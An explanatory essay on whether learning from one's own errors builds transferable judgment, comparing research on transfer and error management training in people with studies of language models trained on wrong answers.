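# Does learning from one's own errors build transferable judgment in people and AI models?

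## What separates learning to judge from learning to avoid one mistake?

Learning from error means using a failed attempt, and any information that follows it, to do better later. People learn this way, and so do language models, the AI programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in the sense that developers score a model's outputs and adjust the model to make low-scoring outputs less likely. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about how far a lesson applies beyond the setting where someone learned it, and AI researchers now face the same question about models.

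An office trainee who deletes a client's file while running a command to clear out a temporary folder may conclude "never use that command" or "check what a command will act on before running it". Either conclusion prevents a repeat, so a supervisor who watches the trainee do the same job the following week can't tell which lesson the trainee drew. The difference appears only on another task, such as a bulk rename that would overwrite half a folder, where checking first makes the trainee safer but avoiding the original command does not.

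Rote avoidance means that the learner stops making one particular error but does no better on different problems. Judgment here means choosing well in cases the training did not cover. A similar distinction applies to AI models: a patch changes a model's behaviour only near the corrected case, while a principle changes it in cases unlike the corrected one. Avoidance is sometimes enough. If one button wipes a server, the learner may only need to remember never to press it. But avoidance and judgment require different tests to detect.

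### Errors and feedback

There is no generally agreed definition of error, as Reason notes in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, though most people accept that an error is some kind of deviation. Reason sorts errors by intention, calling an error a slip or a lapse if the action does not go as planned, and a mistake if the action goes as planned but the plan was wrong. The trainee who mistyped a folder's name made a slip. The trainee who believed that the command only moved files to a recycle bin made a mistake, and has a false belief that somebody can correct. The file is lost in both cases, so we can't tell from the outcome alone what there was to learn.

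Errors also differ from violations, which *A New Look at Errors* defines as intentional acts. The distinction matters because some experiments ask students to write wrong answers on purpose, and because some AI training targets misconduct rather than incompetence. Intention is hard to establish in a model, and "error" usually just means an output that fails a standard someone has set.

*The Power of Feedback* (Hattie and Timperley, 2007) defines feedback as information about a person's performance or understanding, whether it comes from a teacher, a book or the person's own experience. Both the missing file and a red cross in the margin are feedback. In *Effectiveness of Error Management Training*, Keith and Frese (2008) argue that errors are informative because they show learners where their knowledge needs work. They contrast this with the view of the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, who equated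 errors with punishment, which can inhibit behaviour but contributes nothing to learning. If Skinner were right, an error could produce at most rote avoidance.

Hattie and Timperley report that feedback on whether a particular answer is right often fails to generalise to other tasks. They cite a 1998 study by Thompson in which students improved on the questions they had received feedback on but did not use that feedback to answer other questions. Feedback about the process behind an answer, including how to detect one's own errors, appears to do more for deeper learning. For example, "wrong folder" and "you didn't list the contents first" may both be true of a trainee's mistake, but only the second identifies a fault in the trainee's process.

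### How far a lesson carries

Transfer means applying what someone learned from one task to a different task. Perkins and Salomon (1992) point out in *Transfer of Learning* that no absolute line divides transfer from ordinary learning, since even a repeat of the same task happens on another day or in another room. Near transfer occurs between very similar situations, as when a mechanic repairs a new model of car whose engine resembles the old ones. Far transfer occurs between situations that seem remote from each other, as when a chess player applies "take control of the center" to politics. Perkins and Salomon regard "near" and "far" as intuitive labels that are not strictly measured.

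*When and where do we apply what we learn?* (Barnett and Ceci, 2002) lists nine dimensions along which a test can differ from the training, including subject matter, physical setting and time elapsed. Barnett and Ceci concluded that estimating a single effect size for far transfer in general is misguided. Readers therefore learn little from a claim of "far transfer" unless the study specifies how the test differed from the training.

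Transfer can also be classified by the solution a test task requires, rather than by its setting. It is analogical if the solution has the same structure as the trained one, and adaptive if the structure differs and the learner has to modify the procedure or devise a new one. Keith and Frese applied this distinction strictly when they sorted studies. They counted a study that tested people on the training tasks under greater time pressure as analogical, because the tasks were harder but not different.

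Two problems can look different and still have the same solution. The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle about moving rings between pegs, and psychologists have rewritten it as a story about monsters passing globes to one another, with logically equivalent rules. Perkins and Salomon report that people who have practised one version usually don't notice the connection, but can apply their strategy to the other once somebody points it out.

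They explain such results with two mechanisms. Reflexive transfer occurs when a new situation is similar enough to the old one to trigger a well-practised response, which is how a car driver copes with a rented truck. Mindful transfer requires the person to work out the general pattern and look deliberately for places where it applies. It can work across much less similar situations, but it takes effort and often does not happen. In a classic example of failed transfer, the psychologist E. L. Thorndike reported in 1923 that students who had taken Latin did no better in their other subjects than students who had not.

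A lesson learned in one situation can also hurt performance in another. Psychologists call this negative transfer, and the National Research Council's *Learning and Transfer* (2000) illustrates it with Luchins and Luchins's water-jar puzzles, in which earlier experience limited how well people handled new problems. A trainee who now refuses to delete anything, and lets the disk fill up, has the same problem.

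All this suggests a ladder of tests, each rung further from the original error.

| Rung | What the test changes | The trainee's version | What success shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Same task again | Nothing of substance | Clearing the same folder | The error has stopped; rote avoidance is enough |
| 2. New instance | The details, but not the kind of solution | Clearing a different folder on another machine | Near, analogical transfer |
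| 3. New type of task | The structure of the solution | A bulk rename, where the danger is overwriting | Adaptive transfer |
| 4. New domain | The subject matter | Checking which offices rely on a supplier before cancelling the contract | Far transfer |

This order is only approximate, because a test in a new domain may keep the old solution intact, as the monster story does, and may then be easier than a new type of task in a familiar domain. Hints also affect difficulty. Wong (2023), in *Deliberate Erring Improves Far Transfer of Learning More Than Errorless Elaboration*, separates transfer into recognising that old knowledge is relevant, recalling it and applying it. Wong's far-transfer test asked students who had read about vaccines to reason about forest management, and told them that the questions were related to what they had studied. The students therefore didn't have to recognise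 the connection themselves, whereas the office trainee gets no such hint before the bulk rename.

### What a fair comparison needs

A learner who improves after making an error and being corrected has also practised and has usually seen the right answer. Either could explain the improvement, so a study needs a comparison group that gets the same practice and sees the same answers without making the error.

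The most basic control is equal practice without errors. Wong had students write deliberately wrong versions of sentences from a science text and then correct them, and compared this with spending the same time writing correct paraphrases. Both methods made students produce something of their own, so extra effort could not easily explain a difference in results.

Another control gives some learners only the correct answer. If they do just as well as learners who first made an error and were then corrected, making the error did not help. Metcalfe et al. (2024), summarising earlier experiments, note that making an error usually helps people remember the right answer, but only when corrective feedback follows.

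Giving learners someone else's error is also useful. In a later experiment, Wong gave students a text containing another student's errors and asked them to find and fix each one. The students had the information in the errors without the experience of making them.

Many studies lack one or more of these controls. In error management training, for example, trainers encourage people to make errors while they practise. All 24 experiments that Keith and Frese gathered on this method compared it with another kind of training, and none included an untrained group. They can therefore show which training worked better, but not how much either one helped compared with no training.

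The timing of the test matters too, because scores taken during training can favor the method that teaches less. Keith and Frese describe an experiment by Shea and Morgan (1979) in which people learned three movements, either in blocks or in random order. The block group did better during practice but worse on the test afterwards.

Studies usually report the difference between two groups as an effect size, written d or g, which is the gap between their averages measured in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around the average, and g includes a correction for small samples. In Wong's experiment with other students' errors, for example, 40 undergraduates made and corrected deliberate errors in one text and corrected someone else's errors in another. They averaged 2.80 on the transfer test after working with their own errors and 2.03 after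 correcting someone else's, with standard deviations of 1.04 and 1.05. Dividing the gap of 0.77 by the average standard deviation of 1.045 gives an effect size of about 0.74. If scores followed a bell curve, the average score after working with one's own errors would be higher than about 77% of the scores after correcting someone else's.

Wong reports 0.61 for the same data. Because each student used both methods, one can also divide by the spread of the students' individual differences, which was larger here and gives 0.61. Both numbers are valid, but effect sizes from different designs are not directly comparable. As a rough benchmark, Hattie and Timperley put the typical effect of schooling on achievement at 0.40.

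### How a language model learns

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) uses the phrase "The quick brown fox". If the training text continues with "jumps", training should make "jumps" the most probable of some 32,000 candidates. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it:

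P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Suppose a model gives "jumps" a probability of 0.5, then "over" 0.8, then "the" 0.9. It will produce that three-word continuation with probability 0.36.

These probabilities depend on the model's weights, the adjustable strengths of the connections inside it. Training changes the weights to reduce the loss, which for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.05 gives a loss of 3.0. In this narrow sense all model training is learning from error, but the harder question concerns whole answers that are wrong.

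The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages of AI model development. Pre-training on enormous amounts of text produces a base model. Fine-tuning then trains that model further on chosen examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples contain the desired text, and the model learns to predict it token by token, as in pre-training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own outputs, and training rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. The rewards and penalties may reflect human preferences or an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right or a program runs.

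A model's policy is its current way of responding. On-policy data are outputs of the model being trained, while off-policy data come from another model, a person or an earlier version of the model. This resembles the difference between a learner's own errors and someone else's.

An out-of-distribution test uses cases unlike the training data. Chu and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained models on a card game in which the player combines four cards by arithmetic to reach 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as ten in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, so a model that had only memorised "king means ten" would fail. In a second task, models learned to follow compass directions through city streets and were then tested with "left" and "right". Lambert (2025) reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, in the text-only version of this test,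 reinforcement learning raised accuracy per step from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning cut it to 1.3%. On the ladder, this is a short step beyond a new instance, because one rule changed but the goal stayed the same.

Reinforcement learning penalizes wrong answers and trains on the model's own outputs, while supervised fine-tuning does neither, so the comparison does not show which difference explains the result. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the two in a study of how much earlier ability a model loses during new training. Lambert reports that training on the model's own outputs accounted for the whole difference between the methods, and that pushing the model away from wrong outputs had no discernible effect. Because the study measured forgetting, it does not settle whether penalties help on new problems, but it shows why experiments on models need controls as much as experiments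 on people do.

A model can meet an error, its own or another's, in several ways:

- It can read the error as text in its context, the material it processes before answering, perhaps beside a user's complaint or a failed program's error message. The weights do not change, so the lesson lasts only as long as that text remains available.
- Reinforcement learning can penalise the error and make it less likely. The penalty may be a single number for a long answer, with nothing to indicate which step went wrong.
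- Fine-tuning can use the wrong solution as text to copy, either because many of its steps are sound or with a label that marks it as wrong.
- Fine-tuning can present the wrong solution and train the model to write a criticism of it.
- Fine-tuning can present the wrong solution and train the model to produce a corrected one.

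## How much can a wrong answer tell a learner?

When a student guesses on a question with four equally likely options, hearing "wrong" leaves three options, while seeing the right answer leaves one. Information theory measures this difference in bits, where one bit is the information needed to decide between two equally likely possibilities. Cutting four options to one gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and cutting four to three gives log₂(4/3), or about 0.42 bits, so "wrong" gives the student about a fifth as much information as the answer does.

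The more possible answers a question has, the less information a learner gets from "wrong" compared with being told the right answer. With a thousand equally likely answers, "wrong" gives about 0.0014 bits and the right answer gives almost 10. This may partly explain why, in the experiments Metcalfe and colleagues summarised, errors helped memory only when corrective feedback followed.

Learners rarely consider all the options equally likely, though, and the more plausible a wrong answer seemed, the more they gain from the correction. A student who was 70% sure of an answer gains about 1.7 bits of information on hearing that it is wrong, because the other options together had only a 30% chance. A student who gave the same answer a 1% chance gains about 0.01 bits.

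All these bits concern a single question. Learning that salt water is not a compound doesn't by itself settle anything about other substances. Whether the correction helps with other substances depends on which general rules the learner had in mind and how many of them it eliminates.

### Learning by elimination

In *Version Spaces*, Mitchell (1977) described how a program can learn a rule by discarding every candidate that conflicts with an example. The version space is the set of rules that fit all the examples so far. Trinity College's *Version Space Search* outlines the 1982 form of the method, in which a positive example makes the candidate rules more general and a negative example makes them more specific.

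*Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*, from the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, works through a case in which a program predicts which articles a person reads. Each article either is or isn't about crime, academic, local and about music. The program considers only rules that combine simple requirements, such as "about crime and not local". A rule can require each feature, forbid it or ignore it, which makes 3⁴ = 81 rules, plus one more that says the person reads nothing. Five examples are enough to eliminate 80 of the 82:

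| Article | What the person does | Rules left |
|---|---|---|
| Crime, not academic, not local, music | Reads it | 16 |
| Crime, not academic, not local, no music | Reads it | 8 |
| Not crime, academic, not local | Skips it | 6 |
| Not crime, not academic, local | Skips it | 5 |
| Crime, academic, not local | Reads it | 2 |

The second example eliminates music as a factor, since the person read one article with it and one without. The two remaining rules are "reads anything about crime" and "reads anything about crime that isn't local". They differ only on local crime stories, so the program can predict the person's choice for 7 of the 11 kinds of article it has never seen.

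Together, the skipped articles eliminated only three rules, but one of them was "reads everything". Every article the person reads fits that rule, so only a negative example can eliminate it.

Now suppose the program also allows rules with arbitrary exceptions, such as "reads everything except academic articles about local music". There are 16 kinds of article, and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to divide them into read and skipped. Each example halves that number, so 2,048 rules remain after five examples. For any kind of article the program has not seen, those rules split evenly between predicting that the person will read it and predicting that they will skip it. The program therefore learns from a skipped article only to expect a skip for that one kind.

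The two programs gained similar amounts of information. If all rules start out equally likely, the first gained 5.4 bits by cutting 82 rules to 2, and the second gained 5 bits by cutting 65,536 to 2,048. But the second program learned only about the five articles it saw, so the number of bits alone can't predict transfer.

The textbook concludes that a learner needs some bias to generalise. The first program has a restriction bias, because it excludes most rules from the start. This makes it brittle. If the person reads an article about music that isn't about crime, or somebody mislabels one example, the program may have no rules left that fit the examples.

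A preference bias is less restrictive, since the learner allows every rule but favours simpler ones. For example, the office trainee from the previous section might be about to use two unfamiliar commands. The trainee thinks there is a 50% chance that one shared rule makes both safe or both dangerous, and a 50% chance that they are unrelated. Either way, the trainee starts with a 50% chance that each command is dangerous. If the first turns out to be dangerous, the trainee should raise the chance that the second is dangerous to 75%. A trainee who saw no chance of a shared rule would stay at 50%, however bad the first accident was.

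### Near misses

Patrick Winston's 1970 MIT doctoral thesis, *Learning Structural Descriptions from Examples*, described programs that learned concepts from scenes of toy blocks. According to Cardiff University's *A Blocks World Learning Example*, the program takes one known instance of a concept as its definition, generalises the definition to include other instances, and then restricts it to exclude near misses.

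A near miss is a negative example that differs from a positive one in very few respects, ideally one. An arch, for instance, is two upright blocks with a third across them. If a teacher shows a learning program the same blocks with the third on the ground and says this isn't an arch, the program can infer that the uprights must support the top block. If the teacher pushes the uprights together and says this isn't an arch either, the program can infer that there must be a gap between them. Winston's lecture *Learning* presents the arch program as an example of one-shot learning, because a single well-chosen example can settle whether a feature matters.

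In the article example, a skipped article gives the program more information when it differs in fewer ways from the first two articles. After those two, eight rules remain, one for each combination of "crime", "not academic" and "not local". If the person then skips an article that differs from them only in not being about crime, only the four rules that require crime remain. The program gains one bit, and the feature responsible is clear. A skipped article that differs in two respects, like the third one in the table, leaves six rules and gives 0.42 bits, without showing which difference mattered. One that differs in all three leaves seven rules and gives 0.19 bits.

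To gain this advantage, the program needs a correct example to compare with the near miss and a way to represent the feature that matters. Likewise, a person who has never noticed whether the uprights touch learns little from seeing them pushed together.

### What people gain from contrasts

In *Do contrasting examples facilitate schema acquisition and analogical transfer?*, Gick and Paterson (1992) tested whether close contrasts help people, too, to form a general pattern and apply it elsewhere. Smith and Gentner (2014), in *The Role of Difference-Detection in Learning Contrastive Categories*, cite that work as evidence that people learn more from comparing two cases that are identical except for one crucial structural difference.

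Smith and Gentner themselves used looser contrasts. They gave 152 people in the United States two descriptions from one field, one of positive feedback and one of negative feedback, neither of which used those terms. In physiology, for example, one described a tumour whose hormones cause more growth, which produces more hormones, and the other described healthy cells that release chemicals to slow their own growth. Everyone listed differences between the two, but half listed similarities first. All the participants then sorted 16 new scenarios into the two types, 12 of them from fields they had not studied.

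People who stated the key difference sorted 79% of the scenarios correctly, against 52% for those who did not (d = 1.37). The gap was larger in fields they had not studied (d = 1.50) than in the one they had (d = 0.88). This is analogical transfer to new subject matter, but people who learn quickly may be better at both noticing differences and sorting. The study randomly assigned only the instruction to list similarities first. That instruction doubled the share of people who stated the key difference, from 28% to 57%, but Smith and Gentner's coefficients imply that it raised sorting scores by only about three percentage points.

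A contrast can also have a narrow effect. In *The role of contrast in category learning*, Altenhof and Lupyan (2025) taught 223 students to name four categories of unfamiliar shapes (A to D), arranged in a circle so that each category had two neighbours. During training, some students always saw A-shapes next to B-shapes, while others always saw them next to D-shapes. In a later naming test without feedback, students were more likely to confuse a shape with the neighbour they had never contrasted it with. When students had to pick the right shape for a name, the benefit of contrast was also smaller for less typical shapes, which had not appeared in training.

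Looking for differences may even draw attention to the wrong things. In *Comparisons promote a tradeoff between generalization and individuation* (2025), Ichien and Kan showed people pairs of paintings by the same artist and asked for either a similarity or a difference. In the first of two experiments, each with 352 people, those who had looked for similarities were better at judging whether a new painting was by one of the artists they had seen (d = 0.39). In the second, those who had looked for differences were better at recognising the exact paintings (d = 0.22). Both paintings in a pair belonged to the same category, so their differences could not mark its boundary the way a near miss does.

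Nokes and Ross (2007), in *Near-Miss versus Surface-Different Comparisons in Analogical Learning and Generalization*, found a different trade-off among 30 students learning rules of probability. They used "near miss" to mean a second valid problem in which the same objects swapped roles. Among the weaker half of the students, practice on these problems helped them put numbers into the right places in a given formula (d = 0.51), while practice on problems with a different story helped them choose the formula (d = 0.32). That half had only about 15 students, so the results are suggestive at best, but they fit the distinction between recognising that old knowledge is relevant and applying it.

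Comparing cases in general has better support. *Learning Through Case Comparisons* (Alfieri, Nokes-Malach and Schunn, 2013) combined 57 experiments and found an average advantage of d = 0.50 over other ways of studying, such as taking cases one at a time. People learned more when they were asked to find similarities and when they were tested immediately. The average includes comparisons between two correct examples, so it doesn't measure how much a wrong example adds.

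### Wrong answers and language models

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, isolated what a language model learns from wrong answers. They started with Mistral-7B, a small open model, and ARC, a set of grade-school science questions. One question is about which substance is a compound. The right answer is table salt, and one tempting wrong answer is salt water.

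They fine-tuned one version of the model on questions paired with right answers and another on questions paired with wrong answers. The second version receives no penalty for anything. It learns to predict wrong answers in the same way that the first learns to predict right ones. To answer a test question, the combined system, called Likra, scores each option by the difference between the two versions' log probabilities:

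score(answer) = log P₊(answer | question) − log P₋(answer | question)

Suppose the version trained on right answers gives "salt water" a probability of 0.30 and "table salt" 0.25, so on its own it would choose "salt water". If the version trained on wrong answers gives them 0.50 and 0.10, dividing the first version's probabilities by the second's gives 0.6 and 2.5, and the combined system chooses "table salt".

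Mistral-7B initially scored 60.0% on the ARC test. Fine-tuning on right answers alone raised this to 66.3%, and adding the version trained on wrong answers raised it to 81.2%. Two other small models also made large gains on ARC, and all three made large gains on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of a short text.

Accuracy jumped by nearly 15 percentage points when the number of wrong answers went from 64 to 128, although this took only eight more updates to the weights. Doubling the number of right answers typically added less than one point. Right answers were almost unnecessary, since pairing the untrained model with the version trained on wrong answers produced a similar learning curve.

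If the learner is told only that each answer is wrong, 64 wrong answers to four-option questions carry about 27 bits of information. A gain of 15 points means about 175 more correct answers on the 1,172 test questions, and supplying those answers to a learner who knew nothing would take 350 bits. The fine-tuning therefore can't have taught the model that much science. Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the model already had the knowledge but also gave high probabilities to other plausible answers.

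Measurements on the test questions support this. Training on right answers made right answers more likely but barely reduced the probability of plausible wrong ones. Training on wrong answers made plausible wrong answers much more likely and right answers less likely, even though that version's fine-tuning data included no right answers. Subtracting that version's score therefore helps rule out the plausible wrong answers that training on right answers left almost as likely as before.

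More plausible wrong answers helped more, as Winston's work would suggest, and wrong options from the same question helped most. But even unrelated text helped. With "is playing the piano" as the wrong answer to a question about compounds, the system still reached about 70%, above the model trained on right answers alone. Some of the gain may therefore come simply from comparing two models' scores, rather than from anything the model learned about mistakes in science.

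Another possible explanation for the rest is that the second version learned what a decoy looks like, since people who write multiple-choice tests have habits. This is a particular worry for HellaSwag, because a machine wrote its wrong endings and people wrote the right ones. A system that has learned to spot decoys would do well on new questions from the same test but might do no better anywhere else.

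The gain in accuracy is large, but all the tests were multiple-choice, and the training and test questions came from the same benchmark. On the ladder from the previous section, this is success on new instances. Hamdan and Yuret did not test whether training on wrong science answers helps with a different kind of task. Their two-part system also can't easily write text, and they suggest using it to check candidate answers.

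### Manufacturing plausible mistakes

Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, applied the idea to mathematics problems where the model must write out a solution. They trained a separate model to produce wrong but convincing answers, because ordinary wrong solutions often contain obvious flaws.

They first built a reward model, a program that scores how sound a solution looks. Then they used reinforcement learning to train a model to give wrong answers. A well-formatted solution with a wrong final answer earned a high reward, plus a bonus for convincing reasoning. One with a right answer earned only a small bonus for the quality of its reasoning. A badly formatted solution lost a point, which stopped the model from simply leaving out the answer.

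In the second stage, they paired these fakes with correct solutions written by the model they wanted to improve. Preference training on such pairs makes the correct solution more likely relative to the wrong one. They trained three small open models this way, all of which had already gone through ordinary reinforcement learning, and tested the models on five sets of mathematics problems and two sets of science questions.

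Average scores over the seven tests rose only slightly, from 45.1 to 45.6 for Qwen2.5-7B, from 36.7 to 37.4 for Qwen2.5-3B and from 28.0 to 28.3 for Llama3.1-8B. (The paper prints lower averages because it divides the sum of seven scores by eight.) The abstract reports an average improvement of 2.03% over models trained with reinforcement learning, which these scores do not support. Qwen2.5-7B did gain about two points when it received the preference training without reinforcement learning first.

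The comparison with ordinary wrong solutions is more informative. When Di and colleagues used them in the same preference training, all three models averaged lower than after reinforcement learning alone, and the 3B model lost more than four points. When they dropped the requirement that the convincing solutions be wrong, Qwen2.5-7B's average on the mathematics tests fell to 27.0, from 33.3 before any of this training. Convincing style alone was harmful, so the benefit depended on the solutions containing an error.

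The two science tests come closest to testing transfer, since the training used only mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 85.7 to 90.4 on ARC but fell from 39.9 to 36.4 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Llama3.1-8B fell slightly on ARC and rose slightly on GPQA, and only the 3B model improved on both. If learning to reject subtle mathematical errors had given these models a general ability to tell sound reasoning from unsound, the gains should have been more consistent.

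## When does practice that invites errors help people with new problems?

Software tutorials usually list every click in order so that learners make as few errors as possible. In error management training, trainers instead set hard tasks, give little help, and tell learners to expect errors and learn from them. This makes sense only if learners gain something from their errors that they can use on tasks they haven't been shown. If they learned only not to repeat an error, the training would waste their time, because a tutorial could have prevented the error in the first place.

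### Two ways to teach PowerPoint

Keith and Frese (2005), in *Self-Regulation in Error Management Training*, compared the two methods by teaching 55 education students to make slides in PowerPoint 2000, which none of them had used before. Each student attended alone for two and a half hours. Everyone first read a two-page manual about the menus and practised on a simple slide by following written steps. They then spent 30 minutes of training trying to reproduce two printed slides, one with shapes and text boxes and the other with a table.

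Eighteen students, the error-avoidant group, received step-by-step instructions for both slides and were asked to follow them closely. The other 37 received no information about how to make the slides. They worked beside a poster with messages such as "The more errors you make, the more you learn!", which the experimenter also repeated aloud. During the second slide, 20 of these 37 also had a list of questions to ask themselves, such as "What am I trying to achieve?" All 55 students knew how to undo an action, so they could easily reverse a wrong click.

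For the test, everyone reproduced three harder slides without the manual. Keith and Frese divided the work into 64 small subtasks and sorted them by how closely they resembled the training. Inserting a four-by-four table after practising with a three-by-three one counted as analogical transfer. Making a bar chart, which the training had not covered, counted as adaptive transfer. The groups did about equally well on the familiar subtasks, but the students who had trained with errors did better on the new ones (d = 0.75). The new subtasks belong on the third rung of the ladder, a new type of task, although the students were still using the same program in the same session.

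By chance, the error-avoidant group started out knowing more of the relevant functions from other programs. The difference between the groups on new subtasks was statistically significant (unlikely to arise by chance if the methods were equally good) only after Keith and Frese adjusted for computer experience. The adjustment is reasonable, but a result from 55 people that depends on it is not strong evidence on its own.

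Keith's dissertation, *Self-regulatory processes in error management training*, includes a second experiment with 110 students. The error-avoidant group did better during training but worse on new tasks afterwards. Students' cognitive ability predicted their scores on new tasks only in the error-avoidant group. The training method may therefore matter most for less able students.

### What the students may have learned

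Keith and Frese proposed that students whose training invites errors practise two skills they can reuse on new tasks. One is emotion control, which here means keeping frustration and worry from distracting them from the task. The other is metacognition, which includes planning their work, monitoring it and evaluating the result.

The researchers measured metacognition by having students think aloud during training and calculating what share of their remarks involved planning, monitoring or evaluating. They measured emotion control with a questionnaire after the test about how students had reacted to difficulties. The training method affected both skills, and both skills predicted scores on the new subtasks. When the researchers held the skills constant, the remaining effect of the training method was close to zero. Psychologists call this pattern mediation, and it is what one would expect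 if the method's whole benefit came through the two skills.

But the experimenters randomly assigned the training method, not emotion control or metacognition. As Keith and Frese acknowledge, students may have rated their emotion control as poor because they had just struggled with the test. The measure of metacognition avoids this problem because it comes from the training phase. However, about a third of the error-avoidant group's remarks consisted of reading or repeating the instructions, which lowers the share of metacognitive remarks whatever else the students were thinking.

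The list of questions is a more direct test because the experimenters assigned it at random. Students who had the list asked themselves more of these questions, but did not do significantly better on the new subtasks than students who had only the encouraging messages. Although groups of 20 and 17 could easily have been too small to show a modest benefit, the one attempt to increase metacognition directly did not produce the improvement that the theory predicts.

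### The average over 24 studies

Keith and Frese's 2008 meta-analysis averages the results of 24 studies covering 2,183 people. In the table, positive numbers favour error management training, and the intervals show the range of values reasonably compatible with the data.

| Studies included | Number of studies | People | d | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 24 | 2,183 | 0.44 | 0.27 to 0.61 |
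| Performance measured during training | 4 | 505 | −0.15 | −0.47 to 0.17 |
| Performance measured after training | 20 | 1,678 | 0.56 | 0.40 to 0.73 |
| Analogical transfer | 13 | 1,647 | 0.20 | 0.02 to 0.39 |
| Adaptive transfer | 11 | 536 | 0.80 | 0.56 to 1.05 |
| Compared with step-by-step training | 16 | 1,257 | 0.58 | 0.39 to 0.77 |
| Compared with exploration without encouragement of errors | 13 | 1,158 | 0.19 | 0.01 to 0.37 |

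On structurally new tasks, an effect size of 0.80 means the average person whose training invited errors did better than about 79% of people trained in other ways. If people had only learned by rote to avoid specific errors, most of the benefit would instead have been on tasks like the trained ones.

The contrast between 0.80 and 0.20 is probably weaker evidence than it looks, because the two averages come from different studies. Studies of adaptive transfer had 49 people on average, compared with 127 for the others, and small studies are more likely to exaggerate an effect if researchers publish only the successes. This is less of a worry here because 11 of the 24 studies were unpublished. Keith and Frese also sorted all 24 studies by type of transfer, including four that measured performance during training. If those four were put in the analogical group, they would have pulled its average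 down. The PowerPoint experiment was small, but it helps because it found the same contrast within a single group of students.

The studies cover a narrow range of skills. The training covered software in 18 studies, database searching in three, and computerised decision-making tasks in the other three. Only six studies recruited employees rather than students, and none measured performance at work. Keith's dissertation leaves it to future research whether people use the same skills on work unrelated to the training, so these studies provide no evidence about the fourth rung, a new domain.

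Effects also varied widely, from 1.44 in a study of word processing to −0.73 in a study of database searching by Debowski, Wood and Bandura. Keith and Frese suggest that learners need to be able to see their errors. Somebody who inserts a table in the wrong place notices at once, but somebody who searches a database may not know whether a better search would have found more. The average effect was 0.56 for tasks that gave clear feedback and 0.19 for tasks that did not, though this difference fell just short of significance. Clear feedback can't be the whole explanation, because another study of database searching found an effect of 0.69 in favour of error management training. Its comparison group explored alone, whereas in the study by Debowski and colleagues a trainer guided the comparison group and corrected errors immediately.

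### Errors or exploration?

Unlike learners in error management training, those in step-by-step training don't explore and aren't encouraged to make errors. Any advantage of error management training could therefore come from exploration alone. People who have to find their own way around a program may learn more about it, whatever they are told about errors.

When the comparison group also explored, the advantage of error management training fell from 0.58 to 0.19 (last two rows of the table). Keith and Frese conclude that exploring and encouraging errors both help, but the evidence for encouraging errors is weak. They used a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction. A conventional 95% interval would run from about −0.03 to 0.41, which includes zero. In the eight studies whose only comparison was with exploration, effects ranged from −0.44 to 0.77. Some of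 those comparison groups were also told to avoid errors, so the average partly reflects the harm of discouraging errors rather than the benefit of encouraging them.

The instructions often change more than the learner's attitude to errors. In *Error orientation in a decision-making simulation program*, the instructions that welcomed errors also told participants that nobody would evaluate their decisions. The other instructions came with detailed guidance and warned that any error could lead to a bad result. A difference between the groups could come from pressure or guidance instead.

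*Examining the Impact of Error Encouragement on Training Outcomes* (Lyons, 2014) tested whether error management training needs to encourage errors. One group received the standard training, a second received error-avoidant training, and a third was told to do their best to avoid errors but learn from any they made. In a complex decision-making task, the first and third groups both did better on adaptive transfer than the second, and did not differ significantly from each other. This suggests people can benefit from their errors without being encouraged to make them. The finding did not carry over to a second experiment on a fine motor skill, where the third group did worse than both of the others. Lyons measured metacognition and emotion control in both experiments, but neither explained the results.

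In *Safety management within the scope of teaching practical clinical skills*, Schmidt, Schauwinhold and colleagues (2024) varied only what students were told about errors. They taught resuscitation to 430 first-year students in medicine and related fields. Before the hands-on practice, some groups watched a video that presented errors as part of learning, some watched one that told them to avoid errors, and the rest watched no video. A week later, 64% of the students shown the first video pressed a practice dummy's chest to the correct depth, compared with 40% or 41% of the students in the other two conditions. But the students had already differed before training, at 46% for those later encouraged to make errors, 27% for those told to avoid them and 35% for those shown no video. From before to after, the encouraged students improved by only about four percentage points more than those told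 to avoid errors. The message made little difference to the speed of compressions. The test repeated the trained skill, so the trial did not measure transfer, but it gives some evidence that welcoming errors did not lead students to learn bad habits.

All these comparisons test the effect of what trainers say about errors. People who explore without encouragement also make errors, so an effect of 0.19 doesn't measure the value of the errors themselves. To measure that, researchers need to vary how often people make errors while keeping the amount of active work similar.

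Aliaga, Bavolek and colleagues (2024), in *Error Management Training and Adaptive Expertise in Learning Computed Tomography Interpretation*, came closer to this with doctors training in emergency medicine. They all studied the same nine brain scans online for an hour, with the same written explanations, and took a test right afterwards. One group examined each scan and answered hard questions, such as what type of bleeding it showed and where, before reading the explanation. A second group did the same with easy questions, such as whether there was any bleeding. A third went straight to the explanation. The doctors made errors on 51% of the hard questions and 16% of the easy ones.

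On test scans that resembled the training cases, all three groups scored about 74% or 75%. On unfamiliar scans, the hard-question group averaged 60.6%, the easy-question group 45.2% and the explanation-only group 40.9%. Based on the reported intervals, the hard-question group scored about 0.9 standard deviations above the easy-question group. The difference between the easy-question and explanation-only groups was not significant. Active work with few errors therefore had no clear advantage over explanation alone, which counts against the idea that exploration accounts for the whole benefit.

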